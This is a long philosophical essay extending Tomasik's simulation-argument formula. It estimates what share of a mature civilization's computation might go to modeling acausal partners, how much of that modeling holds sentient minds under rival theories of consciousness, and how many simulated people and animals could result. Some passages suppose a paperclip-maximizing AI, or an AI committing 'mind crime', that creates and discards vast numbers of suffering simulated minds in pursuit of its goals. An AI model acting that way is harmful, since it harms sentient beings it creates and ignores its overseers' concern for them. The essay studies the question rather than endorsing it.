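*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) examines whether altruists do more good by helping those alive now or by trying to influence the next few billion years. The far future could contain vastly more life, which is a reason to try to influence it. But advanced civilizations might also run many short simulations of planets like the present Earth. A person who decides to help others now would then be making the same decision in all of those simulations. Efforts to influence the far future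 would matter only on the real planet, because most simulations would end early.

To compare the two, Tomasik derives

**L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)**

L/S is the good done by aiming at the far future divided by the good done by helping now. E is the amount of sentience on Earth over the next century or two, and N is the amount that an average civilization's computers eventually produce. T is how much more it matters to influence future experiences, which may be more intense and easier to control, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing them. F is the fraction of all computed sentience that goes into simulating planets on the verge of colonizing space. E/N may be below 10^-30, so F matters much more than E/N unless F is also close to zero.

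He measures sentience in "sent-years". One sent-year is the experience a typical human has in a year, and a year of experience for a creature with a simpler mental life counts for less.

Tomasik sets F at 10^-6, where F is the share of computed sentience that goes into simulating the period just before a species colonizes space. He supposes that 10^-4 of computed sentience goes into ancestor simulations of any kind, and that 1% of those show this period. The rest might show the origin of life, prehistory or the first years after superintelligence arrives. He gets 10^-4 by imagining, for example, a 0.05% chance that advanced civilizations devote 20% of their computed sentience to ancestor simulations. He also says that the share of computing used to simulate planets in this period might be close to 100% or below 10^-15. The Center on Long-Term Risk's web version, which Tomasik last revised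 in 2018, has the same figures.

Tomasik's 10^-4 is an expected value, which can be far from the typical case. He says he generally chose figures higher than he would accept as medians, and in his example the whole 10^-4 comes from a 0.05% chance that the share is 20%. If one civilization in two thousand uses 20% of its computation to simulate its ancestors and the others use almost none, 10^-4 is the true average, and those few civilizations run nearly all the ancestor simulations. If civilizations are all alike and Tomasik doesn't know what they are like, the true share is probably much lower than 10^-4, with a small chance that it is 20% everywhere.

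Tomasik didn't need an accurate value for F. He sets T at 10^4 and D at 10^-3, which reduces the formula to 10/F, and his F of 10^-6 makes the far future ten million times more important. F can't exceed 1, so with that T and D the far future would still be at least ten times more important even if civilizations did nothing but simulate such planets. He treats the result as provisional because other inputs could reverse it.

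The 1% figure looks low for simulators who want to predict other civilizations. A search for the origins of superintelligences would concentrate on the last decades, as Tallinn's does, whereas a historian might be equally interested in every period. Raising the 1% to 50% would give F = 5 × 10^-5.

### From F to the modeling share

F includes simulations run for any reason, such as science, entertainment or the value civilizations see in the simulated lives. If a tenth of these simulations serve to predict acausal partners, the relevant figure falls from 10^-6 to 10^-7. It could fall to zero, since a civilization that reasons causally might still simulate many planets out of curiosity.

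F also measures sentience, while the modeling share, s, measures operations. Tomasik points out that if simulations contain more sentience per operation than other computing does, 10^-4 of the sentience takes less than 10^-4 of the operations. To convert one measure into the other, let F_a be the part of F that serves acausal modeling, and let q be the fraction of all the civilization's operations that run minds with experiences. If a mind takes the same computation wherever it runs, then

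**s = F_a × q / m**

where m is the sentient fraction of the modeling. Statistical models and simulations of simplified people probably contain no experiences, so F ignores them. A civilization that relies on them has a low m, and therefore a larger modeling share than F suggests.

Suppose F_a is 10^-7. If a civilization uses half of its computing to run contented inhabitants, and 1% of its modeling is sentient, s is 5 × 10^-6. If nearly all its computing is mindless, with q at 0.01%, and 10% of its modeling is sentient, s is 10^-10. The same guess about F gives modeling shares that differ by a factor of 50,000.

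F also leaves out some modeling that does contain minds. Tomasik excludes simulations of only a few people in a small area, although a civilization might learn a lot by simulating just the team that builds a partner's first powerful AI. He also counts only the period before colonization. For a species like humans, simulating the minds of the last century takes about a tenth of the computation needed to simulate the minds of its whole history, so simulators who started every run at the beginning of that history would do about ten times as much computing as F includes.

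F includes almost none of the computing spent on simulating mature civilizations. Tomasik imagines a civilization that simulates two others far into their futures, each simulation a fifth as large as the civilization itself. If the period before colonization holds 10^-20 of the sentience in each simulation, F is about 10^-20, even though the two simulations take two-fifths of the computing. Including what F omits can only raise the estimate of s, while excluding the other motives can only lower it. Converting sentience to operations could move the estimate either way.

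### Arguments without a number

Bostrom left open the possibility that mature civilizations run hardly any simulations of their past. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that someone can consider this likely and still conclude that she is probably in a simulation. Suppose that if she knew she was real, she would think there was a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like her, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. She would then expect an average of ten simulated people for each real one.

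Now suppose she doesn't know whether she is real. She is nine times as likely to be real in a world without simulations as to be real in a world with them. In a world with them, she is a hundred times as likely to be simulated as real. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 100 to 9 + 1, or ten to one. Thomas proves that, in general, the odds that she is simulated are at least as high as the number of simulated people per real person that she would expect if she were real.

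Thomas relies on Bostrom's claim that a mature civilization could run enormous numbers of simulations with negligible resources, even on a whim. He doesn't estimate how likely this is or how much computation it would take. The expected number of simulations can be very high even if their expected share of computation is tiny. For example, a civilization with a one-in-a-thousand chance of running a billion detailed histories like ours would run a million on average. A billion histories would take 10^-28 of its computation, so the expected share is only 10^-31. A one-in-a-thousand chance that it uses 10% of its computation for simulations would raise the expected share to 10^-4, and simulations run on a whim would add almost nothing to that.

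Thomas's ratio also counts only people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. A civilization that wanted to know what strangers value would mostly simulate other species, and those simulations would not affect the ratio.

The online essay *Our Reality* describes a motive for devoting more computation to such modeling. It suggests that a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, is simulating our world. Such an AI would want to know what other superintelligences it might meet as it spread through space, partly to decide how many resources to put into weapons. The essay argues that there are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than of superintelligence, so the AI would simulate many species up to the point where each builds a superintelligence. It would stop there because simulating the superintelligence itself could be dangerous.

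According to the essay, the AI might command thousands of galaxies and devote "significant resources" to this work, but would keep as much as possible for its main goal. It would save computation by faking most of the cosmos and most of history, and many apparent people might have no experiences. The essay also gives reasons it could be wrong. The AI may not need simulations to predict its rivals, or intelligent life may be so rare, and space may expand so fast, that the AI expects never to meet a rival.

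Some readers thought the share would be much smaller because simplified simulations would be enough. One suggested that the AI might simulate only the brains of a few decision-makers in full. Another compared the problem to testing a poker-playing program, where a tester learns more by replaying the hands whose results vary most than by replaying hands the program always folds. Simulators could likewise start most of their runs from historical turning points and reach the same accuracy with fewer runs.

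The rivals in the essay are not acausal partners, because the AI expects to meet them. Even an AI that reasons causally would have this motive to model them. But the resulting estimate of which goals superintelligences tend to have is also what a civilization needs for cooperation through correlation. A civilization that had already computed this estimate for defense might need little more computation to serve its acausal partners.

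The economist Robin Hanson expects little simulation of the past. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he doubts he is living in a simulation because people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers. *Fading Past Blocks Simulation Argument* turns the idea into a model. The population grows exponentially, simulated ancestors make up a constant fraction *a* of it, and interest in each past period fades *b* times as fast as the population grows. If *b* is above 1, the number of simulated people from a given generation for each real one is *a* × *b* / (*b* − 1). If simulated ancestors are always 1% of the population and *b* is 2, each generation has one simulated person for every fifty real ones.

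This model describes interest in one's own ancestors. A civilization that studies the origins of superintelligences to predict its partners would not lose interest just because its own origins were longer ago, though it might stop once it had stored enough results.

### Comparison with present spending

No estimate of the share for acausal modeling seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), concerns computing on Earth. Its method projects the world's total computing capacity, estimates what fraction will run digital minds, and compares the result with the computation each mind needs. This has the same structure as Rsm/k, except that a single fraction covers minds run for any purpose. One example assumes 10^18 operations for each second of a mind's experience, a hundred times the value of k used here.

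*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) assumes that a civilization uses 1% to 10% of its power for cognition, because farming, manufacturing and transport need much of the rest. Data centers used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, according to the same paper. If a galactic civilization used only 1% to 10% of its starlight for computing, R would fall by a factor of ten to a hundred, but s would not change, because it is a fraction of the computing that is done.

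Current spending on research and intelligence gives another rough comparison. By official counts, the world spends 2% to 3% of its output on research and development. The published intelligence budgets of the United States came to about $100 billion in 2023, a little under 0.4% of the country's output. If a galaxy-scale civilization devoted 0.4% of its computing to modeling acausal partners, that share would be 4,000 times Tomasik's F.

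This is weak evidence. Governments have causal reasons to study foreign states, which can attack, trade and sign treaties, but they spend practically nothing on predicting civilizations they can never contact. Much of today's research also aims at new technology, which a mature civilization would already have. Finally, a share of output is different from a share of computing. A society that devoted 4% of its output to computing, including 0.4% to computerized prediction, would use a tenth of its computing for prediction.

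The difference in scale matters even more. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the galaxy assumed here produces 5 × 10^23 times as much. If the stakes stay at the same fraction of the budget and each run takes the same energy, the best share is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget when α is 1, so 0.4% becomes about 6 × 10^-15. When α is 0.1, it becomes 3 × 10^-5. The share would stay at 0.4% only in a contest like the one between rival modelers, where the best share doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

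## How much of the modeling would contain sentient minds

Converting Tomasik's guess into a share of computation requires m, the sentient fraction of the modeling, which the examples so far assumed to be 1% or 10%. Its value depends on how detailed a civilization chooses to make its models and on whether models that detailed feel anything. Whether they do depends on what consciousness is, which scientists and philosophers dispute.

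### Why counting models misleads

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) expects most simulations of large societies to contain no conscious minds, even if the conscious minds in the rest come to outnumber living humans. The same could easily be true of a civilization's models of its partners. Even then, m need not be small, because it measures computation rather than the number of models, and detailed models take far more computation.

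Suppose a civilization runs a million models and only one is detailed. If the detailed model takes 10^12 times as much computation as each of the others, the others together take about a millionth as much as the detailed one, which therefore uses about 99.9999% of the modeling computation.

The gaps between the methods described earlier are of this kind. One detailed history takes as much computation as a million coarse simulations or 10^19 statistical histories. A civilization that chose its numbers of runs sensibly would not run enough of the smaller simulations to close these gaps. When the returns exponent is 1, the best number of runs is inversely proportional to the square root of the computation per run. With equal stakes in both methods, a civilization would then run a thousand coarse simulations for every detailed history and still spend 99.9% of their combined computation on the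 detailed histories.

Copying a mature peer could outweigh even that. Copying a peer's first thousand years takes 10^67 operations, while all 3 × 10^17 detailed histories in the first worked case take 3 × 10^53. If copied minds are sentient, a civilization that made one such copy would have an m roughly equal to the sentient fraction of the peer's computing. That fraction could be high if the peer used its computers mainly to run contented inhabitants, and close to zero if it used them for mindless work.

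A high m doesn't guarantee many minds, either. A civilization could do all its modeling by having one human-like mind work out an argument over 30 years. That modeling would consist entirely of the mind's thinking, so if the mind is conscious, m would be 1 with only one sentient modeler.

### When a model of a person becomes a person

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) suggests that the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation so detailed that it is a person too. He compares this to astronomy. Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles, but they did much better when they calculated, moment by moment, where a simplified version of each planet would be. This let them deduce the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If someone asked such a model of a person whether it was conscious, it would say yes, for much the same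 reason that the original would.

An efficient predictor might not simulate anyone so literally. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a page on a reference site about AI and mathematics, points out that a good model of a human could work with a range of possibilities without considering one exact person. But it adds that this computation may still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about models that leave out some details. Labeling part of a model "abstract" doesn't remove it from the computation, and the whole computation might still be sentient.

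The simplified people in a coarse simulation are a harder case. Each takes 10^10 operations per second, roughly the estimate for a honeybee based on its synapse count. Nobody knows how simple a mind can be and still have experiences. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. On that view, simplified people would feel little or nothing. A simplified person also differs from a bee because its operations go into reproducing human choices, not into seeing or flying.

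### Whether a simulated brain would feel anything

Even a fully detailed brain simulation might be unconscious. A common argument is that simulated water isn't wet, so a simulated brain isn't conscious. Functionalists reply that consciousness depends on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. On this view, a computer whose parts do the right things would be conscious, even if its users call it a simulation.

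Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to make "doing the right things" precise. They consider a tiny machine with two bits, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. The output is x. They compare three ways of building it:

- A computer keeps x and y in two memory cells and updates them at every step.
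- A circuit has separate parts for each step and never uses any part twice.
- A table lists the right output for every possible sequence of inputs.

The computer, the circuit and the table all give the same outputs, but only the computer has lasting parts that play the roles of x and y, so that setting y to 1 by hand changes everything that follows in the way it should. The circuit has no single part that is y, and the table has nothing corresponding to y unless someone builds it in. A recording of one run is even further from the original, because it can't respond to a different input. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organization, anything with the same organization has the same consciousness, whether or not it is a simulation. A simulation need not copy every molecule if small differences in organization make only small differences in experience.

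Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that consciousness depends on such organization. If it depends on the chemistry of living cells, digital simulations may not be conscious. Kanai and Ma also leave open whether an ordinary computer has the right organization, since that depends on its hardware as well as its software.

These distinctions matter to a modeler who wants predictions without creating minds. On this account, replaying stored results would create no new experiences, but the modeler would learn nothing new. A lookup table would be too large to build. If a person's senses take in 10^8 bits per second, the figure Bostrom uses, a table covering every possible input for one second would need 2^100,000,000 entries. A circuit that never reused a part would need more than a trillion copies of each part to simulate a 50-year life in millisecond steps, and only some theories imply that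 such a circuit would be unconscious.

Integrated information theory leads to a much lower m. It holds that a system's consciousness depends on how far its parts affect one another as a whole that can't be broken into independent pieces, which is measured by a number called Φ. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that digital computers would experience next to nothing even while running faithful simulations of the human brain. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the software makes no difference because consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure.

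*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains why supporters of integrated information theory deny that a simulated brain would have a high Φ of its own, as a pattern in the software. They look for the parts and the level of description with the highest Φ, including the level of the software. But everything the software does passes through hardware such as a serial processor, which carries out one instruction after another, so they conclude that Φ is low at every level. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system, and the two have fundamentally different causal structures.

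Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because they think a theory of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept and talk about it. Under integrated information theory, a system could have very high or very low consciousness whatever its psychological abilities. The theory's defenders reply that theories should compete on how well they explain consciousness in humans, and that impressive machines are not evidence either way.

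Under the theory, some mature civilizations could still have sentient models, because a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. A civilization that wanted to simulate trillions of brains might find hardware with that structure most efficient. It could instead choose serial hardware to keep its models unconscious, though this would work only if the theory were true.

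Saad puts the chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at about 60%, if nothing halts technological progress over the next century. A mature civilization would have better technology, which is a reason for a higher figure. But he is estimating whether any such simulation is possible, and one designed only for prediction might not contain conscious minds. The worked figures below use 60% as the probability that a detailed simulated brain is sentient, not as the share of simulated people who would be. If functionalists are right, nearly all of them might be sentient, and if integrated information theory is right and the hardware is ordinary, almost none would be.

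### What a detailed simulation spends on minds

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that perhaps 99% of the computation in an accurate simulation of Earth might go to lifeless processes. Ocean currents and the clay and water in soil would have to be simulated even if few animals lived there. If he is right, a history whose brains take 10^36 operations would take 10^38 in total, and m could hardly exceed 1%.

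The share of computation spent on brains could be much lower. If simulating the surroundings in detail raised the total to 10^50 operations per history, as in an earlier example, brains would account for only one part in 10^14, although each history would contain the same 100 billion people.

For a civilization that wants to learn what strangers value, 99% seems too high. It needs realistic weather and harvests, but not the position of each raindrop. A coarse model of the climate and soil would probably be enough, even if the people had to be modeled in detail.

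The simulators could also compute less of the surroundings by simulating fewer places. If they modeled only the team that builds a partner's first powerful AI, there would be almost no landscape to compute, so nearly all the computation would go into brains. Tomasik doubts that such small simulations would be accurate, because it is hard to fake a conversation with someone without simulating that person, and the person's own acquaintances would have to be believable too. He thinks it might be easiest to simulate the whole world.

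Animals could raise m. Most neurons on an Earth-like planet belong to invertebrates, as Tomasik notes, so simulators who computed every neuron might run far more insect minds than human ones. But they might instead use stored patterns of behavior or simple rules, like those that control video game characters, in which case the animals would probably feel nothing. Someone predicting a civilization's values would have little reason to simulate what insects feel.

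Tomasik also cautions against assuming that only the inhabitants can feel. He thinks low-level subroutines, the small programs from which larger ones are built, might have mild experiences, and he includes them in his measure of sentience. Arbital gives the example of a program that allocates memory, which might be conscious if its most efficient design happened to be an agent that reflects on itself, though it need not feel pleasure or pain. On this view, the software that schedules a calculation of ocean currents could be conscious even if the calculation isn't.

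The figure of 10^16 operations per second for a human-like mind already covers the whole brain, so the parts that don't contribute to experience are not a reason to lower m further. Tononi and Koch hold, for instance, that the cerebellum doesn't give rise to consciousness, though it has more neurons than the cortex. Subtracting it from m would count it twice.

### Reasons to avoid sentient models

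Saving computation is a weak reason for a galaxy-scale civilization to avoid simulating minds. In the first worked case, the detailed histories take only 3 × 10^-20 of its budget. If mindless models gave equally good predictions but took 100 times as much computation per run, the civilization's combined loss from computation and ignorance would rise from about 6 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 of its budget, after it adjusted the number of runs. Even a slight concern for simulated people would justify that increase.

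Concern for simulated minds could therefore matter a great deal. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the danger that an AI will create conscious beings within its own mind and possibly abuse them. He and Shulman suggest that preventing it may require regulating the private thoughts of AIs. Arbital lists modeling alien civilizations as one way mind crime could happen. One reason it gives for such modeling is that an AI's decision theory may lead it to consider how its choices matter through versions of itself that aliens might be simulating.

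Yudkowsky worries about modeled people dying as much as about them suffering. A predictor considers many hypotheses and discards most of them. If each hypothesis is a model detailed enough to be a person, the predictor might create trillions of people and end their lives when the models predict badly, and these people could outnumber the real ones.

A civilization could try to treat its models well. Arbital mentions storing simulated people instead of discarding them, and keeping them happy. But a simulated history that left out war and famine would be a poor guide to civilizations that went through both. In a discussion of entertainment, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that contented digital actors could play characters who suffer, as human actors do, so long as the actor's inner model of the character doesn't suffer too. A skilled actor of this kind might predict what a starving farmer would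 do without anyone starving, although that skill might require an inner model that does suffer.

Some partners might object to sentient models. One of Tomasik's examples of trying to improve the far future is spreading the idea that detailed simulations of ecosystems are wrong because the animals in them suffer. A civilization with such values might refuse to cooperate with one that creates minds that suffer. Critch expects respect for boundaries and consent to be widely shared norms, and people inside a simulation have not consented to it. Bostrom and Shulman write that if many other civilizations consist largely of digital minds, those civilizations may judge humanity by how it treats the forerunners of such minds.

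Under evidential reasoning, a civilization might have a selfish reason not to simulate sentient minds. The people it would simulate resemble its partners' ancestors, and its partners may be simulating people who resemble its own. If their decisions correlate, its restraint is evidence that its partners also refrain. A civilization that cared only about its own kind could therefore still decide not to simulate other species' ancestors.

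This pressure would be hard to enforce, because a partner would have to predict whether another civilization runs sentient models. An accurate prediction might require a detailed model of that civilization, perhaps one that itself contains minds. A partner using cruder methods could still give less help to the kinds of civilization it expects to create victims, but this would also punish careful civilizations of those kinds.

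### Reasons a civilization might run them anyway

An AI that cares only about making paperclips would not mind creating victims. It might still avoid doing so to keep the goodwill of any partners it cooperates with that do mind. Otherwise, it would choose whichever models predicted best.

A civilization that cared whether its models were sentient would need a way to recognize minds. Yudkowsky proposed a test called a nonperson predicate, which must return 1 for every program that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for any other program. A result of 0 guarantees that the program is not a person. Because the test may return 1 for programs that aren't people, it doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness. A test that always returned 1 would be safe but useless, because it would never approve a model. In 2008, Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial test to offer.

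Arbital explains why it is hard to find a useful test for ruling out people inside a program. The test would have to approve some complicated programs that model humans well. It could not approve a whole category of programs that can carry out any computation, because one of them could contain a person. Even gravity simulations might fall into such a category, since an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle encode a computer that runs a mind. If the test blocked the obvious ways of simulating people, a search for the best remaining predictor might settle on a disguised person that the test had missed.

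Asking an advanced AI to solve the problem could make it worse, because the AI might simulate people thinking to work out what they would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought. One commenter pointed out that the test might create minds while examining a program. Another thought the danger was exaggerated, because an AI with only a rough grasp of its makers' views could avoid the worst offenses and ask about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could learn enough about people to do this without simulating some of them.

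A mature civilization may have solved these problems long ago, possibly after harming some sentient simulations. But experiments might never settle which theory of consciousness is right, since a conscious simulation and an unconscious one could give the same answers. A civilization that believed integrated information theory would run any simulation on ordinary computers without hesitation. If functionalists were right, its m could be very high even though it cared about suffering. A civilization that made the opposite mistake would avoid detailed simulations unnecessarily.

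Saad thinks humans might make the first kind of mistake. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, he sees about a 40% chance that people will run thousands of them without realizing that they contain minds, about a 60% chance that people will run thousands intentionally, and a 25% chance that nobody will run them on that scale. The figures add up to more than 100% because people might run some simulations knowingly and others unknowingly. The estimates concern humans in the next century or so, who will understand consciousness much less well than a mature civilization could.

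The need for accuracy gives even a careful civilization some reason, though probably a weak one, to risk creating sentient models. In the worked case, a civilization that relied on arguments and statistical models alone might lose only a millionth of its budget. If it would give up that much to avoid creating billions of victims, it should do without sentient models. Accuracy would matter more in a contest between rival modelers, where one that fell behind could lose a large part of the stake.

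### From zero to about one-half

The table below describes an imaginary civilization that uses most of its modeling computation for detailed simulations, split equally between brains and their surroundings. The product in each row is that row's contribution to the expected value of m.

| Part of the modeling | Share of modeling computation | Chance that it feels | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and proofs by human-like thinkers | negligible | 60% | about 0 |
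| Statistical models | negligible | 0% | 0 |
| Coarse simulations of simplified people | 10% | 5% | 0.005 |
| Detailed simulations: surroundings | 45% | 0% | 0 |
| Detailed simulations: brains | 45% | 60% | 0.27 |
| **Total (m)** | **100%** | | **about 0.28** |

Every entry is a guess, and the 5% for simplified people is the least supported. If surroundings took only 5% of the modeling and brains took 85%, m would be about 0.5. If lifeless processes took 99% of each detailed simulation, as Tomasik suggests they might, m would fall to about 0.01, and nearly half of that would come from the simplified people. m would be 0.05 for a civilization that ran only coarse simulations and 0 for one that ran only statistical models.

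The upper figure of 0.5 for m, the fraction of modeling that contains sentient minds, is an average over theories of consciousness. The fraction is at least 0.85 if detailed simulated brains are sentient and close to zero if they aren't. The same theory is true everywhere, so running more simulations or considering more civilizations would not bring the actual fraction closer to 0.5.

Civilizations that avoid sentient models would lower m by less than their share of all civilizations. Suppose nine in ten avoid them, and each uses a thousandth as much computation on its mindless models as each of the others uses on detailed simulations. The remaining tenth then does 99% of all modeling, so m across all modeling computation is almost the same as if nobody had abstained. Multiplying the average modeling share across all civilizations by their average m would give a tenth of the correct amount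 of sentient computation, because the civilizations that model most are also the ones that simulate minds.

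## How many minds this could create

A galaxy-scale civilization could run about 3 × 10^40 human-like minds at once if it ran nothing else. Multiplying that ceiling by the modeling share, s, and the sentient fraction, m, gives the number of minds that exist at any moment because the civilization is predicting acausal partners. The table shows this number for four scenarios and compares it with the roughly 100 billion humans ever born.

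| Scenario | s | m | Minds at once | Minds per human ever born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentient models | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared estimate | 3 × 10^-20 | 1% | 10^19 | 100 million |
| Tomasik's guess | 10^-6 | 1% | 3 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Separate deals | 1% | 50% | 2 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^27 |

In the shared-estimate scenario, the civilization averages many simulated histories into one estimate of its partners' values and reuses it for a billion years. In the separate-deals scenario, it models so many partners one at a time that the modeling uses up a stake of 1% of its budget.

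The comparison with humans ever born is conservative, because those humans lived over the whole of history, while the simulated minds all exist at once. A billion years has room for 20 million successive lives of 50 years, so the shared estimate alone would involve about 2 × 10^26 lives. Running minds faster wouldn't change this total, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster takes a thousand times as many operations per second. Fewer minds would exist at once, but each life would end sooner.

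### Why the largest scenario sets the average

Suppose the four scenarios have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, in the order of the table. The expected number of minds is then about 2 × 10^36. Almost all of it comes from separate deals, the scenario with a probability of 1%. Tomasik's guess contributes 3 × 10^31, less than a ten-thousandth as much, and the shared estimate contributes 3 × 10^18.

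Even if she lowered the 1% chance of separate deals to one in a million, they would still supply nearly nine-tenths of the average. They would contribute as little as Tomasik's guess only at about one in seven million, and nobody can judge the habits of unobserved civilizations that finely. She also doesn't expect the true number to be near the average. She thinks zero is the most likely number, and she is 99% sure that the true number is less than a thousandth of the average.

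The average is finite because physical limits prevent the assumed computers from running more than 3 × 10^40 minds. But computers that erased only one bit per million operations would raise that ceiling by a factor of 100 million. If the shares stayed the same, a one-in-a-million chance of such machines would multiply the average by about 100.

How useful the average of 2 × 10^36 minds is depends partly on what the probabilities describe, as it did for Tomasik's expected share. If they describe how common each scenario is, so that 1% of civilizations model partners separately, the average is close to the real number of minds per civilization. If they describe uncertainty about a single scenario that all civilizations share, the real number is far from the average.

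Someone who simply maximizes expected value ignores this difference. She would rather prevent 0.1% of the suffering in the separate-deals scenario than all of it in the other three, although she is 99% sure that her effort will achieve nothing. Philosophers call an extreme version of this attitude fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes it as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse, and likewise for good outcomes. Russell examines two recent arguments for the view and finds neither persuasive.

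Rejecting fanaticism doesn't settle how to treat a probability of 1%, which few people would call tiny. The effect of ignoring anything below some threshold can also depend on how finely the scenarios are divided. The separate-deals scenario includes many possibilities, with different numbers of deals and kinds of partner. If it were divided into a thousand equally likely versions, each would have a probability of one in 100,000, and a threshold that admitted the whole scenario might exclude all of them.

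The average is almost exactly proportional to the 1% figure, which is invented. Choosing 0.1% instead would make the average about a tenth as large, and no evidence favors either choice. The four numbers are therefore more informative listed separately than averaged.

### Factors that depend on one another

The values of s, m and the computation per mind, k, can't be chosen independently, as they are in the table. In the shared-estimate row, for example, the share of 3 × 10^-20 assumes that each history takes 10^36 operations, which covers only the people's brains. If weather, soil and oceans take 99% of the computation and only 1% is sentient, each history takes 10^38 operations. With a returns exponent of 1, the civilization then runs a tenth as many histories, about 3 × 10^16, and its modeling share rises tenfold. This gives 10^20 minds at once, ten times the figure in the table.

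Directly counting runs avoids the error. Each history contains roughly 10^20 seconds of human-like experience, so 3 × 10^16 histories spread over a billion years keep about 10^20 minds running at any moment. Detailed surroundings reduce the number of minds only because each run then takes more computation, leaving room for fewer runs.

Changing k, the computation a mind needs, affects the number of minds less than the formula suggests, for the same reason. If k were 10^14 instead of 10^16 and the modeling share s stayed fixed, there would be 100 times as many minds. But a civilization that balanced computation against ignorance would run ten times as many histories and cut s to a tenth, so there would be only ten times as many minds. If k were 10^21, the number of minds would fall about 300-fold, although the ceiling would fall 100,000-fold. In a contest between rivals, s stays fixed, so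 the number of minds is inversely proportional to k.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik similarly worries that reducing the number of wild animals in a simulated world may free computation for more simulated worlds. If 10% fewer animals let the simulators run 10% more Earths, almost as many animals would suffer as before. He adds that simulators with a scientific purpose may need only a limited number of runs and may use the saved computation for something else. The square-root rule gives a result between these two cases. If animals took up all the computation, having 10% fewer of them in each run would lead to about 5% more runs, and the total number of animals would fall by about 5%.

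If abstract methods such as arguments and statistical models predict partners well, a civilization has little reason to run the detailed simulations that use most of the computation and contain the minds, so s and m are both lower. Multiplying an average s by an average m then gives too low a number, as it does when most civilizations avoid sentient models. Suppose there is a 99% chance that abstract methods are enough, so that s is negligible and m is zero, and a 1% chance that they fail, so that s is 10^-6 and m is 50%. The average s is 10^-8 and the average m is 0.5%. Using these averages gives about 1.5 × 10^30 minds. The correct average is 1% of the number in the second case, or about 1.5 × 10^32, a hundred times higher.

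Concern for simulated people works in the opposite direction. A civilization that knows its detailed models have experiences has a reason to run fewer of them, so a high m can come with a low s.

### What the lives would contain

A civilization that wants to learn what evolved species value needs realistic histories. In most societies before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so a realistic history of a human-like species would include tens of billions of child deaths, as well as plague, slavery and war. Across 3 × 10^16 such histories, about 10^27 children would die.

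The simulators' choice of which periods to run could make the typical life better or worse than this. If they started most runs at historical turning points, they would simulate an unusual number of invasions, famines and revolutions. If they reran only the last century before superintelligence, most inhabitants would live after the main advances in medicine, though the human version of that century includes a world war and several famines.

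Tomasik expects that simulations run for scientific accuracy would mostly lack extremely intense emotions. A civilization that created minds for the sake of their experiences could make those experiences far more intense than anything on Earth, but people in a model of a partner's past would feel roughly the same joys and pains as the people they represent.

Simulated animals could vastly outnumber simulated people. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) calls large-scale simulations of evolution "suffering factories". In its scenario, a superintelligence simulates the last 500 million years of evolution to learn which values intelligent species tend to reach. This would help it prepare for trade or war with superintelligences it may meet, and identify acausal trading partners among those it can't meet.

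The estimate starts from about 10^25 neurons alive on Earth at any moment, mostly in tiny worms called nematodes and in arthropods such as insects. Over 500 million years, that is about 10^41 neuron-seconds. Simulating one neuron in detail takes about 10^7 operations per second, so replaying that history once takes about 10^48 operations, which computers powered by a single sunlike star could finish in about three weeks. Because evolution depends on accidents, the superintelligence would need many replays to separate trends from chance. A million replays would contain as much animal experience as 500 trillion years of Earth's present biosphere.

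The arithmetic is correct except for the number of animals in a replay. Drescher gives this as 10^22, but that is the number alive at one time. The estimate assumes an average life of about three hours, because most hatchlings die almost at once, and this implies about 10^34 animals per replay.

A galaxy-scale civilization could easily run such replays. With a returns exponent of 1 and a stake of 1% of its budget, it would run about 3 × 10^11 of them, using 3 × 10^-14 of its computation. About 2 × 10^33 simulated animals would exist at once. If each replay ended with one human-like history, only about 10^15 simulated people would exist alongside them.

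It is much less clear that a civilization would need them. Drescher accepts that a simulator interested only in values could model a few thousand people and their ancestors in detail and fill in the animals with simple rules. The amount of suffering would then be close to that in Earth's present biosphere, or lower. The high estimate applies to simulators who want to study evolution itself, including how cooperation or tool use arises from interactions between nervous systems.

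A civilization looking for partners has some reason to study evolution, but it could use statistical models for most of the 500 million years and simulate brains in detail only for the people at the end. Even for the last 100,000 years, simulating every animal neuron would take 3 × 10^44 operations by Drescher's figures. That is 300 million times as many as simulating the people's brains, so any simulator who didn't need the animals would leave them out.

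Tomasik values an experience by multiplying the creature's sentience, the intensity of the emotion and its duration, and gives the example of a fly with a hundredth of a human's sentience. If a replay included animals, they would together count about 10^16 times as much as the people at that weight, and still 10^12 times as much if each animal had a millionth of a human's sentience.

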